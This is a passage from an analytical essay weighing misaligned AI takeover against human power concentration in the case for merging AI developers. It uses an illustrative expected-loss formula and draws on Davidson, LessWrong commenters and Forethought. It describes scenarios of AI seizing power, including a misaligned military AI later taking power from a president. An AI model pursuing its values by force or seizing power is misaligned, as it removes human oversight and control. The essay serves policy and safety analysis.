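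If competition between developers is the only reason people would lose influence, and merging ends that competition, then a merger is worthwhile when the loss would otherwise occur in at least 47% of those futures. Both camps would then support it. But much of the pressure to replace people comes from competition among the businesses and governments that use AI, and merging the developers would not remove it. If merging prevents only a quarter of the cases, the threshold rises to about 75%. If people lose influence because others control the AI they depend on, a merger makes the problem worse and the camps still disagree.

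The thresholds halve for someone who considers gradual disempowerment as bad as a misaligned takeover. On these numbers, someone who shares Critch's 50% estimate could favour merging even in a slow takeoff, mainly because a few people in control might be able to stop a process that nobody could stop otherwise.

### How bad human rule would be

People disagree about the value of w more than the arithmetic implies. With the original numbers, merging is worthwhile in a fast takeoff only if w is below about 0.63, and in a slow one only if it is below about 0.07. In the fast case, if w is above about 1.1, preventing a misaligned takeover does more harm than good, because 90% of the futures saved end in something worse.

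Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards a w above 1. He argues that developers reward AI systems for kindness and honesty, while evolution often favoured selfishness in humans. If an AI seized power, part of its training would have failed, but it might have learned decent values and failed only to learn that it shouldn't pursue them by force. A human who seized power would probably be more ruthless than average and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson also expects a very capable AI to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, although a ruler who followed good AI advice could avoid them too.

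Davidson concedes that much of the training of future AI systems may consist of automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might use much of the future for things that have no value to humans. He still expects such systems to retain some of the values their makers wanted.

Several LessWrong commenters disagree with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One, a former employee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, says researchers there often discussed the issue and recalls that various people on the forum had concluded human takeover was probably better in expectation. Another points out that most human desires involve other people, so a dictator would probably keep some alive. As long as humans exist, a bad regime may eventually end, whereas extinction is permanent. Someone replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation,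 but a ruler who found AI companions more satisfying and didn't need human workers might not care whether anyone else survived.

The most useful objection is that w depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, an AI that takes over may share many human values, so its rule could be better than a dictator's. If alignment is hard, a takeover is more likely and the AI's goals are probably worse, so people who expect this should use both a higher M and a lower w.

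This makes the disagreement over consolidation much wider. With the fast values of C, and if merging always cuts M by a third, merging lowers the expected loss from 0.66 to 0.51 when M starts at 0.60 and w is 0.2, but raises it from 0.81 to 0.90 when M starts at 0.06 and w is 1. The two sides could agree about takeoff speed, the leader's advantage and the merged project's design, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about alignment.

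### How published authors weigh the two risks

Few authors put both risks on one scale. Davidson and Hadshar come closest. They estimate the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at less than 10% and guess that merging wouldn't reduce takeover risk much. They doubt that the danger from misaligned AI, or from the spread of world-ending technologies, outweighs the danger of concentrated power, but they say they haven't modelled the trade-off. In the invented example, if M is 0.10 with several developers and 0.09 with one, and the other fast-takeoff values stay the same, merging raises the expected loss from 0.46 to 0.50, so someone with their beliefs about M should oppose the merger even in a fast takeoff.

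One author argues that the conclusion also holds for readers with a much higher M, because a merger could intensify the race with China, increasing the risk it was meant to reduce, and because it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one. The author adds that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Later in the same thread, a commenter who is apparently also one of the authors expresses more concern about racing. This commenter still thinks two projects are probably better than one, but also that two are probably better than six. Framing the choice as one project or several can obscure this middle option. Going from six developers to two might bring much of the safety benefit and would keep one independent rival.

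In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson ranks coups as perhaps the second most important risk from AI, behind misaligned takeover. He also says that extra work on coups matters more because fewer people are doing it. Only the ranking belongs in the formula. Neglect is a reason for researchers to work on a problem, but it doesn't make a dictatorship more likely or more harmful, so it shouldn't affect a government's decision about a merger.

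Davidson bases his ranking on people's motives. Very few people want to kill everyone, while many want more power, and by default some of them will control very capable AI. He can easily imagine such people taking over and staying in charge for a very long time. This supports a high C, but it doesn't show how much a merger would raise it.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as separate challenges, without giving either a numerical weight. It rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment. In the formula, that view amounts to setting C × w close to zero, so only M matters and any merger that lowers M looks worthwhile at any takeoff speed.

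The formula also omits interactions between the two risks. Davidson told AXRP that a president who knew military AI was misaligned would be unwise to trust it with a coup. A president who wrongly believed it was aligned might go ahead, and the AI could later take power from the president. A merger that makes coups easier could therefore raise M as well as C. Successful alignment could also raise C, because a would-be dictator has less to fear from using AI that is known to obey reliably.

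### Merging now or waiting

Because the case for consolidation depends so much on takeoff speed, governments might keep the developers separate and merge them only if a fast takeoff begins. Waiting avoids the 0.18 loss from an unnecessary merger in a slow takeoff, but it works only if governments can recognise a fast takeoff and act in time.

Davidson and Hadshar agree that if centralisation is bound to happen, it is better to push for a good version early, but they deny that it is bound to happen. A late merger would probably be worse than a planned one. In the fast example, merging reduces M by 0.10, and if a rushed merger lost more than about a third of that reduction, staying separate would be better. A government that took over a company in an emergency would also have little time to bring in other countries or agree on checks, so C might rise above 0.90.

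On the original numbers, one merger in what turns out to be a slow takeoff cancels the benefit of nine correct mergers in fast ones. Even if merging cuts M to 0.10 in the fast case, such a merger cancels the benefit of more than two correct ones.

Waiting can still be the better choice even if the government often fails to merge the developers in time. Suppose that merging cuts M to 0.10 in a fast takeoff, and that a government that waits has a 50% chance of merging the developers in time and never raises a false alarm. Merging now then beats waiting only if a fast takeoff is more than 83% likely. If the government had no chance of acting in time, waiting would be the same as never merging, and the threshold would be 71%, as before.

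Institutions may be too slow for the 50% assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would have happened if the last century had been ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier. Ordinary procedure can also delay decisions in an emergency. In 2020, the US medicines regulator met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

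The opposite danger of merging early is that nobody can reverse it. Separating the companies again would mean dividing staff, models and data centres, and the people running the project might refuse. Davidson's interview includes a case where concentrated power did end. After a military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the soldiers returned the country to more democratic government. The soldiers needed the rest of society to cooperate, but rulers with enough capable AI might not.

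Forethought suggests making an international project's governance temporary. Members would have to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat's members did. By then they would understand AI better and could use it to design something more lasting. An expiry date is useful in a slow takeoff, provided the members still have courts, armies and chip factories that the project can't ignore. In a fast takeoff, the project could gain decisive power before the date arrives.

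Governments could also prepare for a merger by settling the voting rules, the legal powers and the conditions for ending the project before anyone knows who will be in the lead. The remaining difficulty is triggering the merger in time. If developers report their progress every three months and AI research speeds up to 30 times its normal rate just after a report, the next report will cover seven and a half years of progress at the normal rate. A usable trigger would need evaluators inside the companies who can report a speedup within days, and a government that has already decided how to respond.
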